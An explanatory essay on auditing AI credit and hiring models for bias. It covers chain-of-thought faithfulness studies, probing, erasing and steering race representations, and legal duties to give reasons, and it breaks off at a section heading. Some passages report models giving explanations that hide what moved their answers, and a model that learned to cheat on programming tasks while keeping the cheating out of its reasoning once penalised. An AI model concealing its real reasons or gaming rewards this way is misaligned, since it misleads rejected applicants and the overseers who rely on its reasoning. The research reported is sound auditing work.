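When income and repayment history don't explain a gap in approval rates, a lender might look for the cause in its model's written explanations. A rejected applicant usually has no other information about why they were rejected. An explanation helps either of them only if it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually changed the decision.

Researchers can test this without access to the model's internals by extending a matched-pair test. When changing one feature of a file changes the decision, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions that feature.

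Barez, Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The reasoning must be sound, and each step must matter, which rules out any step that could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer. The reasoning must also disclose all the relevant causes. Changing one feature tests for only one cause, so a model that passes may still leave others out of its reasoning.

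### From planted hints to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can be badly misleading. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 some solved multiple-choice questions followed by a new one. In the biased version, the correct answer to every solved question was in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position for the new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues.

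Turpin and colleagues also used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions that test for social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people and asks which one did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. The researchers added a weak clue about each person, and the models cited whichever clue supported a stereotyped answer.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, mention such influences more often than ordinary models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), a black square marked the correct answer to each solved example in the prompt and a possibly wrong answer to the new question. Three reasoning models mentioned the square in 17% to 35% of the cases where it changed their answer, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model.

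Anthropic compares its version of the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student mentions it. In that 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale highest. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

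These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the acknowledgment rate for the same responses was 97.3% by one method and 53.9% by another. The method that gave 97.3% first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion to reach its answer.

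Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user reads. Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same mismatch in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A lender would normally send an applicant something like the final answer, so she could receive a misleading explanation even when the real reason appeared in the chain of thought. An auditor should ask for the full reasoning, though developers of the newest commercial models often release only a summary.

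A model's reasoning can also influence its answer without the model disclosing it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' chains of thought, and the answers changed accordingly. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence in 35.3% of cases when the inserted thought was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme.

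### Do explanations cite what moves the answer?

An applicant's sex or race is a subtler influence than a planted answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, the model chose A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

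The explanations cited traits or skills in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never sex. One explanation for choosing B cited her problem-solving skills. After the swap, another cited A's age and experience as a possible advantage.

Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each feature of a question, they first measure its *causal effect*, which is how far the model's answers shift when the feature changes. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. For the swap of sexes, it is

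0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

They then find the share of explanations that imply the feature mattered, which is zero for sex. The model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between each feature's effect and this share, across all the features. A score of 1 means the explanations cite features in proportion to their effects, and a score near 0 means there is no such relationship.

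They applied the method to 30 BBQ questions, using GPT-4o to identify the features and rewrite the questions. They collected 50 answers to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5), so the ranking could easily be wrong.

A model can also score well when its explanations leave out an important influence on its answers. In one question, a rich man checks the oven temperature at a bake sale and a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, but only 2% of its explanations implied that the men's wealth mattered. Wealth had a causal effect of 0.28, close to the 0.37 for what the men were doing.

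On the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered the models' safety training, but their explanations left this out. GPT-4o's explanations more often omitted this kind of influence, and GPT-3.5's more often omitted social bias. An employer would presumably worry more about GPT-3.5, despite its higher score.

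Explanations were also unreliable on questions that did not involve stereotypes. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the three models scored between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other feature, but its explanations never mentioned it.

### Biased answers without biased thoughts

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an auditor could catch prejudice by looking for it in a model's chain of thought. The study gave five small open models BBQ questions about 11 kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each chain of thought as biased or unbiased. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it differed from the benchmark's correct answer.

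The correlation between whether a model's reasoning was labelled biased and whether its answer was labelled biased was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. It would be 1 if biased answers always came with biased reasoning and unbiased answers never did. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Squaring these figures shows that the label on the reasoning accounted for only 9% to 31% of the variation in the label on the answers.

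The real connection is probably somewhat stronger, because measurement errors usually lower a correlation. A model that answers "unknown" when the text clearly identifies the culprit is wrong but not prejudiced, and Llama must have mislabelled some of the reasoning. Even so, an auditor who read only the reasoning would miss many biased answers and might object to reasoning that did no harm.

The reasoning still had some influence. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, the answers generally became fairer, and biased reasoning made them less fair. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less. Asking models to reason step by step made some fairer and others less fair. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring in Singapore, also found that asking 18 models for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some.

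### Searching for influences nobody suspected

All these tests need somebody to suspect an influence first. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for suspects in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Propose.** Software sorts the files into 10 groups of similar cases and gives three from each to a language model, which suggests features that might affect the decision. It sees only the files, not the tested model's answers.
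2. **Edit.** A language model writes two versions of a file for each feature, one that strengthens the feature and one that removes it. Another model rejects features whose edits also change something else. This eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. **Screen.** The tested model decides the original files. The procedure drops any feature that the model's reasoning already cites in more than 30% of them.
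4. **Compare.** The model decides both versions of each file, starting with 20 files per group and doubling the number at each stage. The procedure also drops any feature that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.
5. **Correct for luck.** McNemar's test shows whether the changes favour one version. Testing many features will make some look important by chance, so the procedure divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tested. With 50 features, each would have to pass at 0.1%. It stops early when the evidence for a feature is already strong or almost certainly never will be, which saves about a third of the queries.

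They tested seven models on the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study and on synthetic loan and university applications. The table gives effects in percentage points and includes only those that mostly went uncited in the models' reasoning.

| Task (number of files) | Favouring women | Favouring minority applicants | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336) | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Spanish ability: 1 model, 4.0 |
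| Loans (2,500) | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | Good English: 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions (1,500) | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

Few auditors would have thought to test whether a loan model responds to formal writing. The discovery matters for fairness because good English and a formal tone can act as proxies for national origin or class.

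To check the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants. When they also told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning, the procedure detected 85% of the preferences. When they told it to state the preference, the procedure correctly excluded every case. However, about a third of the results in the table and others like them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

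The low citation rates also need careful reading, because some decisions change for trivial reasons whenever a file changes. For example, religion had a 3.7-point effect on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions over 2,500 files, a net change of about 92 decisions. If chance had also changed 100 decisions in each direction, perfectly faithful reasoning would cite religion in only 92 of the 292 changed pairs, or 32%, barely above the cutoff. The observed 12.4% could therefore be weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. Running each version several times would show how many changes were due to chance.

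The procedure can also miss a misleading explanation, because it counts a feature as cited even if the reasoning dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan files, it described applicants' backgrounds as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If an applicant's background does change the decision, this statement is false and arguably worse than not mentioning the background.

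### People misexplain their choices too

Human explanations have similar faults. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by applying plausible theories about what usually influences such choices, rather than by observing their own thinking.

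Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found something closer to the nurse example in 2005. They asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some candidates had street experience and others had more formal education. The evaluators tended to change their view of what the job required to suit whichever credentials the male candidate had, rather than rate the men's qualifications as better than the women's, so each could sincerely say they had chosen on merit.

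Rajwal and colleagues assume that people who make biased decisions also have biased thoughts, and they contrast their models with people on this point. These experiments cast doubt on that contrast, at least for the thoughts people can report.

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that discrimination disappeared when evaluators committed to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex. A lender could similarly set a maximum debt-to-income ratio before the model reads any files, which would make it harder for the model to treat the same ratio as acceptable for one applicant and disqualifying for another.

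### Why the law still demands reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Lenders must either give the reasons or tell applicants how to request them, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Explanations must therefore be faithful by law, and a lender that simply forwarded Unspoken's explanations would probably violate this requirement. Because the duty is in the statute, the agencies that have given up disparate-impact claims can't repeal it.

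Congress extended this duty in 1976 partly because it expected that creditors would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That makes sense for a loan officer who would be embarrassed to write down his real reason. A model feels no embarrassment, so any deterrent has to work on the lender, who may be sued if the stated reasons are false or a pretext.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Article 15 also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

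The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

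Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's restriction misses, because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

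All these duties fall on the lender or employer, which doesn't have to use the model's own account. It can change the debts listed in an application, rerun the model and report what would have led to approval. The Court of Justice has suggested something similar, and a regulator can check the answer. But a true explanation may still be incomplete. Unspoken might approve a Black applicant if her debts were £2,000 lower, but also if she were White. A letter that mentioned only the debts would be accurate but would omit the most important fact, that her race affected the decision.

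People might also get explanations of unequal quality. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain identical decisions about people from different groups. Paired explanations differed by about 30 words on average. But the study's main test counts any difference in either direction, and two texts almost always differ somewhat. The study would need to compare several explanations for the same person to show that the group made a difference.

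### Better reasons or better wording?

The best argument for requiring reasons from a system whose reasons can't be trusted is that even an unfaithful explanation gives an applicant something to contest. If the letter puts her debts at half her income when they are really a quarter, she can prove it. If the lender then resubmits the corrected file to Unspoken, the model may deny her again and give a different reason. But if a human reviewer has to approve her once she has refuted the stated reasons, those reasons limit what the lender can do, whatever caused the model's original denial.

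Developers could also try to improve the reasoning. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) built a small model that scores each step of a chain of thought for fairness. They generated 255,000 reasoning steps from BBQ questions, had GPT-4o-mini label each one as biased or unbiased, and trained the scorer on the labels. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%.

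To make a decision, their system samples 32 chains of thought about the same case, averages the step scores within each chain, and takes a vote weighted toward fairer chains. A chain with average score r has a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), so a smaller τ gives fairness more influence. In one example about a defendant's risk of reoffending, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.931, and one that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.699. With τ = 0.2, the neutral chain has about 3.2 times as much weight (exp(0.232/0.2)).

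On the COMPAS data, this reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. It also narrowed gaps in moderating online comments and in predicting occupations from biographies. The decisions themselves improved, so at least some of the models' bias must have been visible in their reasoning.

But the scorer does not check whether a step affected the conclusion. Hall and colleagues show one chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its conclusion on other grounds, and another that used race in its final assessment. The two chains got nearly identical scores, 0.744 and 0.745. The method would be little help with Unspoken, because all the chains there discuss debts and income and would get similarly high scores.

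Hall and colleagues leave the decision-making model unchanged and only reweight its answers. Using such scores to train the model would be riskier, because it could earn the reward by changing only its wording. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and described the cheating in its chain of thought. When they penalised such thoughts in training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A lender that rewarded its model for never mentioning race might lose a useful warning in the same way, by making Cancelling more like Unspoken.

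Training can also make reasoning more candid. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for its causal connection to the answer. In the examples it gives, a model trained with an earlier method followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, while the model trained with CRoS acknowledged the hint. Both still gave the wrong answer. Such candour would help a rejected applicant prove what happened, but it wouldn't change the decision. A lender that trains its model on its explanations should therefore rerun its matched pairs afterwards, because the explanations could improve while the same 40 applicants are still denied loans.

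## Is it a fault if a model represents race or sex internally?

A model's explanations can improve while its decisions stay the same, so an auditor with access to the model's activations may want to check them too. The auditor will probably find that they encode race. Researchers have recovered race from the activations of language models given an applicant's name but not their race, and of models given only a chest X-ray. They disagree about whether this is a defect or just information the model contains, comparable to a loan officer usually knowing an applicant's race after meeting them.

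### How to find race in a list of numbers

To check whether a model represents race, an auditor usually trains a probe on the model's activations for files from applicants whose race she knows, then tests it on new files. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "Black" if the total is above a threshold. Researchers often report the probe's success as an AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen Black applicant above a randomly chosen White one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

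A simpler method is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other, as Tripathy and Buckmann did with Gemma. This gives a direction in activation space. Matched files give a cleaner direction because differences in income then can't affect it.

Both methods require somebody to decide in advance to look for race, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of patterns, using only a few of them for any one piece of text. Researchers label a pattern by reading the texts that activate it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) reports that Ahsan and Wallace explored this approach to racial bias in healthcare models in 2025.

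Such labels seldom match a legal category. Hu and colleagues looked for neurons that lined up with a probe's directions for race. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the "Asian" neurons pushed the model towards words such as "Beijing", and another towards surnames such as Huang and Wang. An auditor who found either neuron would have to decide whether it represented race, geography or surnames.

### Steering and erasing

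Once the auditor has a direction, she can alter it and see what happens. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per file. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction from the White average to the Black average, scaled to length 1, and let one applicant's activation be x = (3, 1). Her position along u is

u·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

*Steering* adds a multiple of u. Adding 2u gives (4.2, 2.6), and the rest of the model then runs on the altered numbers. If a denial becomes an approval, the direction can affect decisions.

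*Erasure* moves every applicant to the same position b along u, often the average over all applicants:

x′ = x − (u·x − b)u.

With b = 1, this gives

x′ = (3, 1) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28).

Her position along u is now 0.6 × 2.04 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 1, the same as everyone else's. Her position at right angles to u, along (0.8, 0.6), is still 1.8. But if the model also stores part of her income along u, the erasure removes that too.

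### What LEACE guarantees

After the direction that one probe found is erased, a new probe can often find another. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which solves this problem for linear probes. The paper proves that linear probes fail exactly when the groups have the same average activation. LEACE removes the difference between the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. In a test on parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions from a model's activations. An older method, which repeatedly trained a probe and erased the direction it found, removed 360 and still left the information readable.

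By the standard measures of error used in training, no linear probe can predict the attribute after LEACE with a lower average error than giving everyone the same score. This is guaranteed only for the data used to fit LEACE, so a linear probe may still be able to predict the attribute for new applicants.

It doesn't cover nonlinear probes either. Suppose one number in the activations is 0 for every White applicant, 1 for half the Black applicants and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing, but checking whether the number is 0 reveals every applicant's race. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless somebody knows in detail how the data arose.

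The paper also reports an experiment in which a classifier predicted people's professions from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on their short biographies. Before erasure, the rate at which it correctly identified a profession typically differed by 0.198 between men and women. Erasing gender reduced this difference to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158.

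He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a result that probably helps explain this rebound. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. After erasure, one number still separates the two professions:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

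Women and men have the same average score, so a linear probe for sex fails on the whole dataset. Among nurses, though, men score 1.6 and women score 1.0, so the score still reveals sex. If nurses score higher than surgeons and women are more likely than men to be nurses, the averages can be equal only if women score lower than men in the same job. He and colleagues prove that whenever the attribute is associated with the task, this kind of erasure must either leave such differences or destroy the linear signal the task needs.

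They found leftover information of this kind in all four image models they tested on facial attributes. After they tried to erase information about chest tubes from X-ray activations, the presence of a tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They did not test race, but a lender would face the same choice if default rates differed by race.

He and colleagues also warn against the common practice of fitting LEACE, training a linear probe on the same data and reporting the probe's score of 0.5 as success. The mathematics guarantees that score, so it is no evidence that the erasure will work for people outside that data.

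### Encoded or used: the X-ray evidence

A probe is a separate classifier that the auditor trains, so its success doesn't mean that the original model uses race. To find out whether it does, she has to change the information about race inside the model and see whether its decisions change.

Researchers have studied this question longest in medical imaging. Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that models could recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays far more accurately than radiologists can. Other kinds of scan may reveal less. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported lower accuracy for heart ultrasound, and its experiments suggested that the models were guessing race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

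Many people worried that diagnostic models would use race as a shortcut. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to tell whether a model actually used information about race.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that encode more about race, sex and age are also less fair. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then measured how well a probe could read these attributes from each model and how far its error rates differed between groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates, with a correlation of 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs and 0.82 for age in models that identified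 healthy X-rays.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. A correlation across models can't rule that out, since whatever made a model encode more about race might also have made its errors more unequal. Their other evidence is closer to an intervention, because some of the models were trained against an adversary that tried to predict the patient's group from their activations. These models had the smallest gaps between groups, on average, when Yang and colleagues tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

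Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested use more directly. They took six image models, four trained on everyday images and two on medical ones, removed one attribute at a time from the activations with a linear method, and retrained a simple classifier to detect ten findings such as pneumonia. They then measured how much its AUROC fell. The data covered 230,697 images and 24 attributes, three of which appear here:

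| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUROC) | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifier depended most on heart failure, although a probe detected sex and race more easily. Attributes mattered when they were medically associated with the finding, and how strongly a model encoded an attribute was a poor predictor of whether it mattered.

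Kim and colleagues also measured the gap in diagnostic performance between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. Removing race reduced this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. They attribute most of the gap to differences in how common the findings are in each group, and to chance in the smaller groups. They also examined CheXzero, which *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* criticised for missing disease in Black patients. Its gap was 0.059, but removing race lowered its accuracy by only 0.0013. A model can therefore encode race and perform unequally across racial groups without the encoding being the cause.

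The experiment doesn't quite show that the models made no use of race. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small fall in accuracy means that a new classifier can do almost as well without race, even if the old one relied on it. Accuracy is also a poor measure of unfair use. Unspoken penalises Black applicants with good repayment histories, so removing race would probably make it more accurate. An auditor should instead count the individual decisions that change when race is removed.

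Linear removal also left much of the information in place. A more flexible probe could still predict race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear method on five attributes and again found that race and sex mattered least, but they limit their conclusion to linear use of the information. The adversary in Yang and colleagues' study could also remove nonlinear information, which may be one reason removal helped in that study but not in Kim and colleagues'.

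### Race and gender inside language models

An auditor can change a name in a language model's input and see what the model would have decided, but she can't do the same with an X-ray. Nguyen and Tan (2025) built their method on such name changes in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, invented university applications with names that suggested race. The model admitted 62% of White applicants and about 50% of Black applicants.

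Nguyen and Tan then copied part of the activations from one application into another, searching for the part that changed the decision in the same way as swapping the names. The best match was a set of 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, which reproduced the effect of a new name up to 85% of the time. This is evidence that the model uses these dimensions, because the search selects them by their effect on decisions. Nguyen and Tan call them a "race subspace", but names also signal sex and class, and a quarter of a layer could encode all three.

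Next, they replaced each applicant's values within the subspace with the average values, applying the erasure formula to 500 directions at once. Their bias score, which measures how much decisions vary by race among applicants with the same qualifications, fell by 57% in admissions and 38% in a similar hiring task. Telling Gemma not to discriminate had *raised* the score by 45% in admissions.

The fix based on the admissions subspace also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list. In that format, the bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11 only because Gemma's average acceptance rate dropped from 41% to under 4%.

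When the application stated the applicant's race, the pattern of Gemma's decisions changed completely. It accepted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants. Averaging within the subspace reduced that bias, but averaging the whole layer worked about as well, so the subspace had no special role. An auditor who had used names to locate Gemma's representation of race would have learned little about how Gemma treats applicants who state their race.

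Hu and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to guess patients' race from real clinical notes, in which the patient's language or country hinted at it. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons tied to explicit racial words corrected about 80% of the errors tested in Llama, 75% in Mistral and all of them in Qwen. Neurons tied to countries and languages had less effect, even in Llama, where the ones for Asian patients were more active. This suggests that a neuron's activity, like a probe's score, doesn't reliably show how much it influences the output.

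These corrections are less impressive than they sound. If a model wrongly answers "Asian", suppressing "Asian" leaves only two options, one of which is right. The task was also to guess race, whereas a lender wants to know what happens when race should be irrelevant. Hu and colleagues conclude that having such representations "is not inherently problematic", and that bias comes from how a model applies them. Their experiments are consistent with that view but don't establish it for loans or diagnoses.

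In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked whether writing out a chain of thought changes how models handle gender internally. They gave five models multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes in which the right answer was always that there was no way to tell. Reasoning before answering improved some models' accuracy and reduced others'. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 43% to 76% on one set of questions, while Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 78% to 69% on another.

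Pearman and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, in three Qwen models. When the models used a chain of thought, the heads divided their attention more evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words. Probes could still predict whether a model would choose a stereotyped answer, so they concluded that the bias remained and reasoning had only a superficial effect.

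That conclusion goes too far, because their probes predicted the model's own answer, not gender. A model computes its answer from its activations, so the activations should reveal the answer whether or not the model is biased. The mixed results on the questions themselves are better evidence that a chain of thought is an unreliable remedy.

### Should an auditor demand absence?

The argument for a strict standard is that a model can't act on information it doesn't have. If it doesn't represent race at all, race can't affect its decision on any file, however unusual. Tests on matched pairs can't guarantee this, because an auditor can try only a few thousand pairs.

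Some of the medical evidence also supports the strict standard. Yang and colleagues asked how a hospital should choose a model that will be fair on data from elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute they studied, models that were fairer on the original hospital's data tended to be less fair on outside data. Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' groups gave smaller fairness gaps on outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. *Drop the shortcuts* similarly reports that altering medical images made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

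But the argument works only if the attribute is really absent from the model, and an auditor can't establish that. If every probe she tries fails, she knows only that those probes didn't find it. *LEACE* notes that, in the worst case, a network could store an attribute in something like a code that nobody could feasibly read.

Requiring a model to encode nothing about race is also far more demanding than it sounds, because so much other data carries information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race even from vital signs. A model that encodes nothing about race also has to approve both groups at the same rate, so a lender that set this requirement would commit itself to equal approval rates, even if it only meant the model to ignore race.

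Some medical decisions should take into account attributes such as sex, which Yang and colleagues note is a causal factor in breast cancer. They suggest that a model should rely on such an attribute as much as its true causal effect warrants, and no more. A model can do this only if it represents the attribute internally.

Another objection is that a model that doesn't recognise race may fail to notice racism. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, from before and after the training that makes a model helpful and harmless. When they asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt or weapons, the later version agreed 8% of the time, compared with 50% for the earlier one. They also asked both versions to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", without mentioning race. The earlier version paired "black"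 with the negative word 64% of the time and the later version 91%, where an even split would be 50%.

Sun and colleagues then looked inside smaller Llama models. In these word games, the trained model represented "black" more as a colour than as a race. They argue that its safety training applies only when it detects that race is involved. To test this, they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", which reduced the share of biased pairings from 97% to 71%. Further training the early layers to represent the words as racial terms reduced it to 42%.

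This is good evidence that adding a representation of race can change a model's answers for the better. It is weaker evidence that blindness made the model racist. If a model treats "black" as a colour and matches it with a revolver, the pairing may have nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count it as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model chose the negative pairing for Black names only 38.5% of the time. Loan files contain names, so this kind of blindness is less of a risk for a lender. The risk is greater for a model that screens messages for racial abuse, because it can't do that job without representing race.

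### Present, but with no effect on the decision

The lenient standard rules out only the use of race, so Dormant passes, but Unspoken and Cancelling fail. An auditor can test for use by erasing race, comparing the decisions file by file, and counting the changes in each direction, as she would with matched pairs.

Erasure can also detect when a model ignores names but infers race from the rest of the file. Changing the name would not affect such a model's decisions, but removing its internal estimate of race could.

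If a decision changes after an auditor erases a representation, the erasure may only have damaged the model. When Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random dimensions from Gemma, it rejected every applicant. The auditor therefore needs to compare each erasure with the effect of removing the same number of random dimensions.

She must also choose the direction carefully. If she subtracts the average White applicant from the average Black applicant in Income-only, the difference will consist largely of income. Erasing it would change many decisions, and she might wrongly conclude that the model was using race. She can avoid this mistake by comparing files that differ only in the name. Income-only treats these identically, so there is no difference to erase. But this comparison won't reveal the direction in a model that infers race from everything except the name.

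A test that changes no decisions is harder to interpret. The auditor may have erased the wrong direction or missed a nonlinear representation. Hu and colleagues suggest that when one group of neurons is suppressed, other parts of the network can partly compensate. Steering can reveal a possible effect that erasure misses, but adding a very large amount of a direction shows what the model could do, which may differ greatly from what it does with real files. Karvonen and Marks tried erasure on hiring models, and Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma, so researchers have tried both methods on decisions like the lender's.

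It is therefore reasonable to treat an internal representation of race as grounds for further testing, and to call it a fault only if it affects decisions that race shouldn't affect. A lender that finds one should run the intervention on its own files, in the format it uses.

It should also repeat the test after every update. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chandna, Bashir and Sen traced gender and nationality bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 to connections concentrated in a few layers. The important connections changed when the researchers reworded the sentences or trained the models further on text unrelated to bias. Disabling the connections reduced the bias but also affected how well the models recognised names and judged grammar. A lender that disables such connections to make its model fairer would therefore need to check that the model still processes loan applications correctly.

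## What happens when the tests are run on the same model?

An auditor with access to a model's decisions, written reasoning and activations can check whether the three standards give the same result. Two studies come close to this. Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions and found large racial gaps that never appeared in the models' reasoning. Tripathy and Buckmann tested mortgage decisions and found almost no gap, although the model's activations differed with the applicants' names. Gemma-3-12B, which was tested in both studies, treated mortgage applicants equally but favoured Black job candidates once the prompt named an employer.

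### Adding an employer to the prompt

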